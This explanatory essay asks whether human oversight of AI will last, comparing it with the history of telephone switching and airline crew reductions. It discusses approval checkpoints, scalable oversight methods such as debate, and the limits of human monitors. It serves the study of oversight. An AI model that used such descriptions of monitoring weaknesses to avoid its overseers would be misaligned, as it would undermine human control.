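# Will humans stay in the loop? AI oversight plans and the history of automation forecasts

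## What a human checkpoint is and what AI oversight plans try to do

A human checkpoint is a point in a process where the system must wait for a person to act, approve or judge before it continues. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, is a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, before running a project's tests, it displays the command `npm test` with the question "Do you want to proceed?" and waits for the user to choose one of four answers. Two are a plain yes and a no. The other two approve the command but also shrink or remove the checkpoint. One tells the agent not to ask about that command again, and the other switches to "auto mode", in which, according to Anthropic, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode has been the default on several of the company's plans since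 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Human checkpoints are much older than AI. In a manual telephone exchange, no call went through until an operator plugged in a cord. More than once, planners of automated systems have kept a person at such a point, and some years later machines did the work there alone. AI developers and lawmakers now plan to have people supervise AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. Critics suspect that these plans repeat the mistake of expecting the person to stay. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as staying.

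### In, on and out of the loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where it means a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a 1965 review written for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A middle position came later, in debates about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire by themselves while an operator can override them, and those that need no human input. When these terms are applied to other systems, a person *in the loop* must approve each action, a person *on the loop* watches and can intervene, and a person *out of the loop* has no regular part in running the system.

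These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. Human Rights Watch itself counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it judged the supervision too limited to matter. C-RAM, a US gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, was one system that raised this concern. Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, observed that its operator had only half a second to use a veto, and that the human took part "mainly in the initial programming of the robot". Human Rights Watch (2013) also pointed out that the Pentagon's directive on these weapons uses "autonomous weapon system" broadly enough to include weapons with a human supervisor.

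In AI, the phrase "human in the loop" is also ambiguous because, according to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), it draws on three traditions. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in weapons policy the human authorises consequential acts, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback for training the model. A contractor who rates a chatbot's answers the day after it gave them is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but doesn't delay or block any of those answers.

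### Four roles and a test

A person working with an AI agent can do the task, approve each action, watch for trouble, or set the goals and standards. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates these roles with the example of writing a report on the economic impact of generative AI. A user who does the task searches, reads and writes, and occasionally asks the agent for a summary. A user who approves actions leaves the work to the agent, which stops for a decision before it acts. A user who watches for trouble follows an activity log and can hit an off switch. A user who only sets goals and standards writes the request, says what counts as a reliable source, and comes back for the finished report.

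Feng and colleagues distinguish five roles (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer). Their approver has less to do than the one described above, since the agent asks only when it is stuck or when an action is consequential. They mainly argue that the choice of role is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. If they are right, improvements in AI will not take people out of the loop unless someone decides that the agent no longer has to ask.

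People can describe the same change of role as staying in the loop or leaving it, depending on how they define the loop. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. If the process is driving the car, the driver who steers and switches the system on and off is in the loop. If the process is managing speed and distance, the same driver is only on the loop. The US Air Force's planned drone wingmen are a harder case. A human pilot would be "calling plays" for them, in the words of the Air Force secretary at the time. That pilot could be described as in the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a factory line whose products a human inspector checks.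 A manager can describe the same line as an automatic system with separate human oversight, or as one system that includes a human.

This ambiguity now arises in everyday use of coding agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced users approve fewer individual actions than beginners but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent, which may well be right. But it is also a move from approving actions to watching the agent, so a count of human checkpoints would fall.

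The claim that humans will stay in the loop is hard to refute unless "in the loop" is defined precisely. Under a broad enough definition, nearly every system has a human in the loop, even if that person only switched it on. A precise definition depends mainly on whether the person can still change the outcome and whether the system waits for them.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) shows why the first question is needed. It requires an overseer to have "causal power" over the system or its effects, which rules out a mere observer and a person with what the paper calls pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. A checkpoint differs from supervision in general because the system must also wait for the person. The `npm test` prompt meets both conditions. Someone watching a log with a working off switch can change the outcome,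 but the agent does not wait. The C-RAM operator formally has a veto but only half a second to use it. A person who sets goals holds the system up once, at the start, and after that can usually change only the next run.

A checkpoint can pass the test and still be a poor one. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, sends its operator a recommendation and needs a command to fire, so the operator can refuse. But Human Rights Watch reported that the operator must decide almost instantly. Sterz and colleagues add that an overseer must know enough about the situation, have the self-control to act on that knowledge, and want to reduce the risk. A bored or hurried approver can fail to meet all three conditions, even when the system waits for approval.

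### Supervising systems that outperform their supervisors

AI researchers worry most about the knowledge condition. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons it is hard to meet: an agent may produce work faster than anyone can check it, and the work may be in a field the checker does not know. Several research programmes try to work around these problems.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people, usually with AI help, supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version. Participants received questions that were too hard for them and could talk with a knowledgeable but unreliable AI assistant before answering. This worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well" on two sets of questions. Other proposals, which *Calibrating Conservatism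 for Scalable Oversight* (2026) surveys, break a hard judgement into easier ones that people can make, then combine the results. For example, someone who cannot assess a long technical report might still check each of its calculations.

In *debate*, AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, human or AI, who assesses the arguments without doing the underlying task. For example, if the question is whether a large program has a security flaw, one system argues that it is safe and the other points to a particular line, so the judge can examine that line instead of the whole program. In experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, judges were more accurate when they heard a debate than when they heard a single AI adviser that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025. According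 to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did best for a given gap in skill, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

*Weak-to-strong supervision* trains a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's judgements, as a stand-in for humans supervising more capable AI. For example, a small model might label the best move in a set of chess positions, with some mistakes, and researchers would then train a larger model on those labels to see whether it copies the mistakes or learns to play better than the small model. If it plays better, people might be able to train systems more capable than themselves, even with imperfect instruction.

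*Automated alignment research*, in which AI agents do the research meant to make later AI systems safe, moves people furthest from the work. An agent might design a test for whether a new model deceives its users, run it overnight and leave a summary for a human researcher to read in the morning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect that their approach may involve AI taking on more safety tasks if AI speeds up research so much that people have too little time to notice and react to new problems. It is unclear how people would check that much output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on scaling *human* oversight to the code and experiments that automated research would produce, and no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable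 oversight protocols in production.

By the two questions above, much of this work does not create a checkpoint in a running system. Researchers use debate and weak-to-strong supervision largely to produce training signals, so people's judgement enters during training. That judgement can greatly affect the outcome, but once the model is in use, it runs without waiting for a person unless someone adds a separate approval step.

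### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that the roles automation leaves to humans go wrong. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable tries to replace the operator with automation, but leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

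Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that after long enough spent monitoring, an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average. They also need to know the plant's current state. Operators running a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also worried that later generations would lack the experience of the first people to monitor automated plants, who had once run them by hand.

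Monitoring is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then someone must notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators are also supposed to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" because the computer was installed to decide better or faster than they can.

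Bainbridge identified two problems, the monitor's fading skill and the gap between the machine's judgement and the monitor's. For the first, she listed remedies such as practice on simulators or a period of manual control in each shift. The second has no such remedy, and it grows as machines improve. She did suggest that a computer should work by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this makes it less efficient, but the owner would then lose part of the machine's benefit. Mitchell and colleagues apply the first problem to AI agents, arguing that long use of such systems wears down the critical skills that oversight needs. They also describe *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that comes with approving many mostly harmless requests. Scalable oversight in effect tries to solve the second problem by using AI to narrow the gap in judgement.

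### Three claims to test separately

None of this shows that humans will leave the loop. Bainbridge expected that there would "always be a substantial human involvement with automated systems", partly because some tasks would cost too much to automate and partly because the public would refuse high-risk systems with no human component. A human role can be badly designed and still last for decades, so her ironies aren't enough to support the charge that AI oversight plans repeat an old mistake. That charge contains three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

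One claim is that forecasters tended to make *retention errors*, which are forecasts or designs that kept people in a task that machines later took over. The opposite is a *premature-removal error*, a forecast that people would leave a task when they in fact stayed much longer or never left. If forecasters made both errors about equally often, their record is no reason to think that today's planners tend to keep people in tasks too long.

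It is not obvious that current plans depend on people staying in the loop. Shah and colleagues state that for sufficiently powerful systems their approach "does not rely purely on human overseers". If a plan is openly meant to hand some work to AI, it may carry other risks, but it does not mistakenly depend on people continuing to do that work.

The remaining claim is that the pressures that removed earlier operators, such as cost, speed and the machine's better performance, also apply to AI overseers. A telephone operator's job was to connect calls, so a machine that connected them more cheaply made the job unnecessary. The analogy might not hold for an overseer, who is there because someone doubts the machine. Better performance does not by itself remove that doubt, but it may still lead the people paying for the check to see it as a delay and remove the overseer.

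Each claim calls for different evidence. Histories can show in what order people lost their roles and why, though choosing industries because machines transformed them makes removal look more common than it is. Developers' plans and the text of laws are the best evidence of what today's planners intend. They record where a person is supposed to be involved, but cannot show whether that person will be attentive. Experiments measure how many machine errors people catch, usually over hours rather than the years in which skill fades. Usage data show how often people approve actions, interrupt the system or turn off the prompts, but not how carefully they read before they click. Economic models can estimate when a human check is worth its cost, but their accuracy depends on their assumptions about error rates, wages and who pays for the damage.

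## Telephone switching: how the operator was designed in, then removed

When a subscriber to a manual telephone exchange lifted the receiver, a lamp lit on the switchboard. An operator asked "Number, please?", plugged a cord into the socket for the line the caller wanted, and rang the bell at the other end. Sunday Magazine's *Watching The Pulse Of New York Tell Its Life Story* describes the routine in New York in 1910.

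In a large city, most calls needed two operators. An "A" operator took the request and passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the destination and completed the connection. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that at peak times an "A" operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000. The "A" operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. This was a simple human checkpoint, since the operator carried out the caller's request and did not have to judge whether the call should happen.

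### Strowger's automatic switch

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, applied for a patent on a switch to replace the operator in March 1889. Allegedly, the local operator was married to a competitor and redirected Strowger's calls. *The Early Years of the Strowger System* (Hill, 1953) describes the design, in which each subscriber's line had its own switch at the exchange, a shaft with a contact arm that moved inside a cylinder lined with rows of terminals. To call number 315, the subscriber pressed a "hundreds" button three times, and the electrical pulses raised the shaft to the third row. One press of the "tens" button turned the arm to terminal 310, and five presses of the "units" button moved it on to 315.

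The first exchange of this kind opened in La Porte, Indiana, but sources disagree about when. *Why the Bell System Opposed the Automatic Dial Telephone, Part I* (Conklin, 2008) gives 1889, but that is the year of the patent application. Hill says it opened on 3 November 1892, with about 75 subscribers, a brass band and a special train from Chicago. *Common Control Telephone Switching Systems* (1952) also gives 1892, which must be right, since Strowger's company did not exist until 1891.

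The La Porte exchange was crude. Each telephone needed five wires, callers had to remember to press a release button when they finished, and nothing stopped a caller from breaking in on a busy line. A dial replaced the buttons in 1896. Even so, Hill thought the system could not compete on even terms with the best manual switchboards until engineers had made several more improvements, including a central battery to power speech, which arrived in 1905, and automatic ringing, which Conklin dates to 1908.

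AT&T's smaller rivals, the "independents", adopted Strowger's switch, but AT&T, which ran most of its telephone service through regional companies known as the Bell System, did not. Conklin recounts that when a Bell company bought an independent with automatic equipment, it took out the machines and brought back operators. The Bell companies stopped only after subscribers protested and some cities, including Los Angeles, made keeping the dial service a condition of the purchase.

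### Carty's case for keeping the operator

In September 1910 telephone engineers from 22 European nations met in Paris to compare manual, automatic and semi-automatic service. Hungarian and Austrian delegates described plans for automatic exchanges on a large scale, and a Bavarian delegate reported that the public in Munich had welcomed theirs. The United States was not a member, but it had about two-thirds of the world's telephones, and John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, came as a guest. The other delegates had read each other's papers in advance, but nobody knew what Carty would say.

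Carty argued against the automatic exchange. In Conklin's summary of the speech, he objected that callers would have to do the operator's work themselves, that the equipment cost too much to buy and maintain, and that it did not work well enough. He also denied that it saved as much operator labour as its promoters claimed, and calculated that its annual charges were higher than those of manual service. Some of these objections were about the machines of 1910, but Carty was also making a forecast. He told the delegates to plan 20 or even 30 years ahead, and called the automatic system "more and more unsuitable" for the demands of the future.

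Carty preferred a semi-automatic system. The caller would tell an operator the number, and the operator would key it into a machine that made the connection. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, opened a trial switchboard of this type at its New York headquarters that November. One operator could handle about 350 calls an hour without a "B" operator. Carty's plan would have removed many operators while keeping one on every call.

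The company called the trial a success. Buckley (1912) described it as an outsider in *Telegraph and Telephone Matters in America and Europe*. He was chief electrician of New Zealand's Post and Telegraph Department and had toured American and European exchanges to advise his government on what to buy. The operator was there because AT&T wanted one. Buckley noted that the Western Electric machine would also work as a full automatic, with the caller dialling.

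AT&T's engineers wanted an operator partly because they believed that callers liked having someone to help when a connection went wrong. They also doubted that people in very large cities would dial correctly, and they pointed to the many special rates and privileges that subscribers paid for, which operators recognised from marks on the switchboard. Buckley agreed that the special rates and privileges were a difficulty, but he rejected the doubts about callers. He reported that about 60% of subscribers in Munich had disliked the automatic system when it arrived two years earlier, and that fewer than 2% now objected. He did not say who had collected these figures. Subscribers he spoke to in American cities generally preferred automatic service, partly because no operator was "butting" in on the line.

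Buckley also thought AT&T was unlikely to praise its rivals' equipment. Conklin finds some truth in the charge that the company resisted a system because outsiders had invented it. By Buckley's count, the independents were running about 300,000 automatic telephones in some ninety cities, around 4% of the American total. He advised New Zealand to go fully automatic in its four main cities.

Europeans took Carty's idea seriously enough to test it. Siemens & Halske installed semi-automatic exchanges in Amsterdam, Dresden and Leipzig to compare them with fully automatic ones. An Italian commission leaned towards semi-automatic service because it considered Italians too vivacious and too poorly educated to dial. The British Post Office installed fully automatic exchanges at Epsom in 1912 and then at Darlington and Dudley. All three succeeded, but a trial of a different design at Hereford failed.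 Paris, where Carty had spoken, did not open its first automatic exchange until 22 September 1928, according to the telephone-history site Histelfrance (2025).

AT&T changed course within seven years. Feigenbaum and Gross, who worked in the company's archives, found that it had tested automatic equipment almost continuously from 1907. The machines took about a decade to match operators on speed and errors. In 1917 AT&T's engineers advised the regional companies to adopt mechanical switching for local calls in large cities with several exchanges, which they forecast would cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80%. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) adds that the engineers still recommended manual service for smaller cities with a single exchange. The first Bell dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, on equipment from the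 successor to Strowger's company.

It is fair to test Carty's forecast over his own planning horizon. In 1930, 20 years after his speech, 32% of Bell telephones were on dial, and by 1940, 60% were. His speech was a retention error, but the error took a long time to show. A company that followed his advice in 1910 and kept an operator on every call would have done what Bell did with most of its telephones for at least two decades. He may also have been right about the equipment of the day. An internal AT&T history from 1937 records that early pilot tests produced no material savings and no better service, although a company historian had some reason to defend the delay.

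### Why large cities strained the switchboard

A telephone network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, one for each pair of subscribers. The 75 subscribers in La Porte had 2,775 possible connections. According to Histelfrance's *Le système Rotary 1928-1984* (2025), Paris had 45,000 subscribers on 1 January 1910, which makes 1,012,477,500 possible connections. By July 1914 Paris had 65,000 subscribers, 44% more, and about 2.1 billion possible connections, more than twice as many.

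Operators made only the connections that callers asked for, but they had to be ready to make any of the billion possible ones. As a city's network grew, each operator had to reach more sockets and learn more exchange names, and more calls had to pass through a second or third operator. Each call therefore took more work, so the company needed more and better operators.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model in which the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections. If a machine lowers the cost per connection by a fixed amount, a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much. That estimate is probably too high, because between 1902 and 1937 the number of telephones in the United States grew about tenfold, while calls grew sixfold and the industry's employment only fivefold. However, dial service had replaced many operators by 1937, and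 national totals don't show what happened within each city.

Larger cities tended to adopt dial service earlier. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the economists' sample had at least some dial service. The share was 79% for cities ranked 51 to 100, 31% for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest.

According to AT&T's records, a shortage of operators and rising wages were also reasons to automate. Turnover ran as high as 40% a year. One writer warned in 1930 that if the company kept growing at the same rate, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities. AT&T was partly responsible for the shortage, because it recruited almost entirely young, white, American-born women and hired no Black operators until after 1940.

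The census data only partly support the complaint about labour. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women already had jobs were no more likely to get dial service early. They also found that operator jobs had made up a fast-growing share of young women's employment in the cities that later changed over. AT&T was running short of operators mainly because its own demand for them was growing so quickly.

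### What else depended on the operator

Removing the operator took more than a better switch, because the rest of the telephone business was designed around having one. For example, in a city with several exchanges, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, such as "Chelsea 1234". A dial with ten numbered holes could not send "Chelsea". AT&T therefore printed letters beside the digits, so that callers could dial C-H-E as 2-4-3 and then the rest of the number. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that dial service might not have been feasible without these letters.

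Every subscriber also needed a new telephone and a new directory. Someone other than the "A" operator had to time calls and prepare bills. Exchanges needed rewiring and sometimes a new building. Companies' spending shifted from wages to machinery, so they had to go back to the regulator about prices. Preparing one exchange took two to three years. Buckley reported that German subscribers had a legal right to change frequently between ways of paying for calls, and that the Post Office considered automatic service in Berlin impracticable until the law changed.

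Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", one that interacts with all the others, and they use a small model to show why a firm might keep such a task manual even when a machine could do it more cheaply. Suppose that each of the firm's other activities, such as billing, has a basic cost of 1. Automating switching saves 0.1, and so does automating the activity. Doing both by hand or both by machine saves another 0.15. With everything manual, the cost is 0.85. If the firm automates only switching, it saves 0.1 but loses the 0.15 saving, so the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates everything, the cost falls to 0.65, but it must then pay for new equipment throughout the business.

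The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for AT&T. Still, the model shows how a company could test a machine for years, find that it worked, and keep its operators. It also helps explain Carty's semi-automatic system, in which callers would have kept their old telephones and continued to ask for numbers aloud, and operators would still have seen the marks that showed who was paying for what. Buckley wrote in 1912 that semi-automatic service would require no change to the system of charges, while full automatic service would probably force a review of all of it.

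These connections delayed the operator's removal but did not prevent it. Once AT&T had worked out numbering, handsets and billing, it could repeat the procedure in city after city.

### What happened to the operators

To measure the effect on jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of "cutovers", when an exchange changed from manual to dial. They combined these reports with AT&T records and the full US censuses from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample has 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had a cutover before the 1940 census. They used smaller cities because these usually changed over all at once. They then compared changes in employment in cities with and without a cutover over the same years, adjusting for differences by state and city size.

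A cutover reduced the number of operators in a city by nearly half, and the number aged 16 to 25 who were women by 50 to 80%, according to their 2024 paper. These results do not directly test AT&T's forecast of a 70 to 80% reduction, which was about large cities. Many operators stayed on after the machines arrived, to handle long-distance calls, requests for information and emergencies. They tended to be older, probably because this work was harder and required more experience. Most calls now went through without an operator, but callers in trouble could still reach one, as AT&T's engineers had said they would want to.

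The 1920 census recorded about 140,000 operators in the telephone industry nationally. By 1930 there were nearly 190,000, even though almost a third of Bell telephones had switched to dial in the meantime. The network was growing faster than machines were replacing operators, so the occupation appeared to be thriving if judged by employment alone.

Feigenbaum and Gross traced individual operators from one census to the next, using family trees on a genealogy website to follow women who had changed their names on marriage. Ten years later, operators from cities with a cutover were less likely to be working at all than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Only about a third of operators appeared in the family trees, and the economists could follow about half of those, so they reweighted the sample to make it representative. Younger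 women who entered the labour market after a cutover were as likely to find work as before, often as secretaries or in food service.

Dial service removed the operator partly by giving some of the operator's work to callers, who now looked up numbers and dialled them themselves. Carty had been right on this point when he told the Paris conference that the so-called automatic system was "only partly so". Telephone companies taught callers to dial with newspaper announcements, cinema previews and in-person demonstrations. Some people resented the change, and some may have hired secretaries to place their calls.

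### The warning of 1940

Thirty years after Carty's speech, people were making the opposite forecast. Newspapers had reported job losses at one cutover after another, and the issue reached Congress, where AT&T executives faced representatives of the operators' union. The hearings raised the prospect that "in a few years" telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized". This must have seemed a cautious forecast, since 60% of Bell telephones were already on dial.

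The Bell System took another 38 years to convert its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, which changed over at midnight on 4 June 1978. The warning was right about the outcome for local calls but badly wrong about the date, which makes it a premature-removal error. Wartime copper shortages stopped new installations for several years, but Feigenbaum and Gross consider the war and the Depression too brief to explain the delay, which they attribute to the many small places where a machine saved little. In 1940 more than 43% of Americans lived in rural areas, and Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it converted. The early cutovers had been in the cities where dial service paid best, so the pace of the 1920s and 1930s was a poor guide to how long the rest would take.

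Carty's forecast and the one from the 1940 hearings were wrong in opposite directions about the same job. Two forecasts are too few to show which error is more common, so answering that requires forecasts about more technologies.

### Evidence from one regulated monopoly

AT&T is a useful case because some of the usual explanations for delay do not apply to it. The company had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had studied automatic switching since about 1900, so a lack of money or knowledge does not explain why it kept its operators. Regulation does not obviously explain the delay either. From 1913 AT&T was in effect a regulated monopoly, and regulators set its prices to allow a certain return on its capital. This gave it a reason to buy machines, since it could cite the expense when it asked for higher rates. Newspapers did report rate increases alongside cutovers to automatic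 switching.

The effect competition would have had is harder to judge. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that it would have slowed automation, because each company would have had fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of the equipment. Yet the independents, some of them competing with AT&T in the same cities, installed automatic exchanges well over a decade before it did. Buckley's explanation was that a small company could try a new system on its own, while AT&T had to consider the effect on its whole network. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia did the same in 1912 and 1991. The long delay was therefore not peculiar to AT&T, but state postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries, so these cases provide little evidence about competition.

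Apart from AT&T's monopoly, telephone switching was also an easy case because mistakes were easy to detect. A wrong number is obvious to whoever answers, so AT&T could time its operators and its machines, count the errors of each, and know when the machines had caught up. An engineer who wanted to keep the operator had to argue against those figures. Where nobody can easily tell whether a machine's work is correct, it is much harder to compare the machine with a person, and so harder to settle whether to remove the person.

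## The airline cockpit: why three crew roles went and two pilots remain

Plane crashes are as easy to detect as wrong numbers but much rarer, so for decades nobody could tell from the figures whether an airliner was safer with two people in the cockpit or three. In the late 1940s, an airliner crossing an ocean might carry two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. The last three roles have since disappeared, but the two pilots remain, even though autopilots could fly an aircraft across the Atlantic before most of today's pilots were born.

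### Radio operator, navigator and flight engineer

The radio operator sent and received messages, over long distances usually in Morse code. Nick Komons, historian of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wrote in the agency's staff magazine, *World* (1981), that US airlines in the 1920s occasionally carried one when the pilot could not easily reach the radio. In 1930 an executive of Colonial Airways, whose flights averaged about seven passengers, called a crew of pilot, copilot, courier and radio operator "an economic absurdity". Voice radio that pilots could work themselves replaced the radio operator, mostly during the 1940s and 1950s.

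The navigator worked out the aircraft's position over the ocean by measuring the height of stars with a sextant, taking bearings on radio stations, and calculating from speed, heading and time. Doppler radar, which measures an aircraft's speed over the ground, automated part of this work. Inertial navigation automated the rest by measuring the aircraft's accelerations from a known starting point and adding them up to get its speed, then its position. Most airlines dropped their navigators during the 1960s and early 1970s. The Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, crossed oceans with a cockpit crew of three and no navigator.

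The flight engineer started as a travelling mechanic. Pan American put one on its Latin American flights in 1933 because the airfields there had few repair facilities. On its later flying boats, the engineer could reach the engines in flight. By the 1940s the job had changed to watching gauges and adjusting the engines and other systems. On the Lockheed Constellation of 1946, the engineer looked after 395 of the crew's 629 instruments and controls. Self-regulating systems, and later computers that monitored them and displayed faults on a screen, eventually did most of this work, and the pilots took on the rest. Unlike the other two roles, the flight engineer's disappeared only after more than thirty years of argument.

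### The 80,000-pound rule

At the end of the Second World War, US rules required only a pilot and a copilot on domestic flights. Pilots also wanted an engineer on the new four-engine airliners. They had counted 188 items needing attention in the two-engine DC-3 and 445 in the four-engine DC-6. The airlines replied that automatic control of the fuel mixture and better gauges had, if anything, made the pilots' job easier. After several fatal crashes in 1947, President Truman appointed a board of inquiry. In April 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, required a flight engineer on every four-engine airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds at take-off.

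Komons considers this an odd rule. An aircraft's weight is a poor measure of its pilots' workload, and none of the crashes had happened for lack of an engineer. The limit also exempted the 73,000-pound DC-4, the type involved in most of the accidents. American Airlines protested that its DC-6s had no engineer's station, so the engineer would have to sit in a "jump seat" with no controls within reach. The Board answered that an engineer in the jump seat could still improve safety as an extra pair of eyes.

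The Board had created a job without specifying its duties or whether a pilot or a mechanic should do it. Rival unions fought over this third seat through the 1950s, and on one airline crew members chalked lines on the cockpit floor to mark their territory. The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), wanted the seat for pilots partly because jets were coming, and one Boeing 707 could do the work of five DC-6s with no more pilots in the cockpit. American had promised the third seat to its mechanics, so to avoid a strike it gave ALPA a fourth. The person in the fourth seat had no meaningful duties, and airline workers called them the "featherbird". The airlines needed nearly six years and a presidential commission to get rid of the position.

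### The third pilot on United's 737s

In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a workload test. A manufacturer had to show that its proposed crew could do all the work of flying that particular aircraft. The FAA approved the twin-engine DC-9 for two pilots the same year. ALPA then adopted a policy that new types of jet must carry three pilots. In December 1967 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 for two.

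Labour arbitrators put a third pilot on the 737s of United and five other US airlines, according to Komons's second article (FAA, 1981). ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* states instead that Boeing required three people on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy, but this conflicts with the FAA's approval of the aircraft for a crew of two.

The third pilot again sat in the jump seat. An FAA inspector could claim that seat without notice, so the airline could not give the third pilot any duty the flight depended on. One pilot who had flown both the DC-9 and the 737 considered the job the least productive on board.

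The arbitrators who ruled on United's 737s thought that two pilots should ultimately be enough, but that a third would add to safety while the aircraft was new. Other airlines got out of using a third pilot during the 1970s. Aloha won its case because it flew in good weather and light traffic, Piedmont offered its pilots more pay and shorter hours, and Wien endured a 21-month strike. United still had a third pilot on its 737s in 1981, 13 years after its first 737 arrived.

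By then a third pilot was harder to afford. Komons cites an estimate that filling the third pilot's seat on one aircraft cost $200,000 a year, partly because an airline needed four crews to keep the aircraft fully in use. Fuel prices had risen 55% between 1979 and 1980, and Congress had deregulated the industry, so United was competing with airlines that flew the same aircraft with two pilots.

### The presidential task force of 1981

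In August 1980 the FAA approved a larger DC-9, the Super 80, for two pilots. ALPA threatened a one-day nationwide work stoppage. President Reagan responded by appointing a three-person task force to decide whether two pilots could safely fly the Super 80 and the coming generation of jets, and ALPA agreed to abide by the answer. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) drew on specialists from NASA and the Air Force, ten days of public hearings, and observations from the cockpits of dozens of flights. John McLucas, who chaired the task force, had once run the FAA, so he was reviewing a decision by his former agency.

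ALPA argued that three crew members were safer than two, though not that two were unsafe. It reasoned that the cockpit should have a spare person, just as engineers install a backup for every vital system. A third person could watch for other aircraft, deal with interruptions from the cabin, notice the pilots' mistakes, and help if one of them collapsed. The union also doubted that automation reduced work as much as manufacturers claimed. Douglas, the maker of the Super 80, had measured workload by timing each visible task, and conceded that this method missed mental effort. A pilot who no longer moves a lever may still have to keep checking that a computer has moved it correctly.

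The manufacturers and airlines had a good reply to nearly every point. A third person with little to do gets bored and starts conversations that distract the pilots. Two people coordinate more easily than three. If a flight engineer collapses, a pilot may have to leave the controls to work the engineer's panel, whereas if a pilot collapses in a cockpit built for two, the other can reach everything.

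McLucas and colleagues compared 230 accidents to US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. They classed 74 as crew-related because investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
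| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure but more per hour, because three-person aircraft tended to fly longer routes and so spent more hours in the air for each take-off. Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries to passengers and crew on 747s.

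Some of the other evidence favoured the union. In a confidential NASA scheme for reporting mistakes, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews reported a near miss that someone had noticed in time, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. The task force gave these figures little weight because reporting was voluntary and the forms did not record crew size.

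It was less careful with a study that supported the opposite conclusion. In 12 landing accidents involving three-person crews, the third crew member had warned of a deviation from the flight path only twice. But a study of accidents leaves out every flight where a warning prevented one, so it cannot show how often such warnings work.

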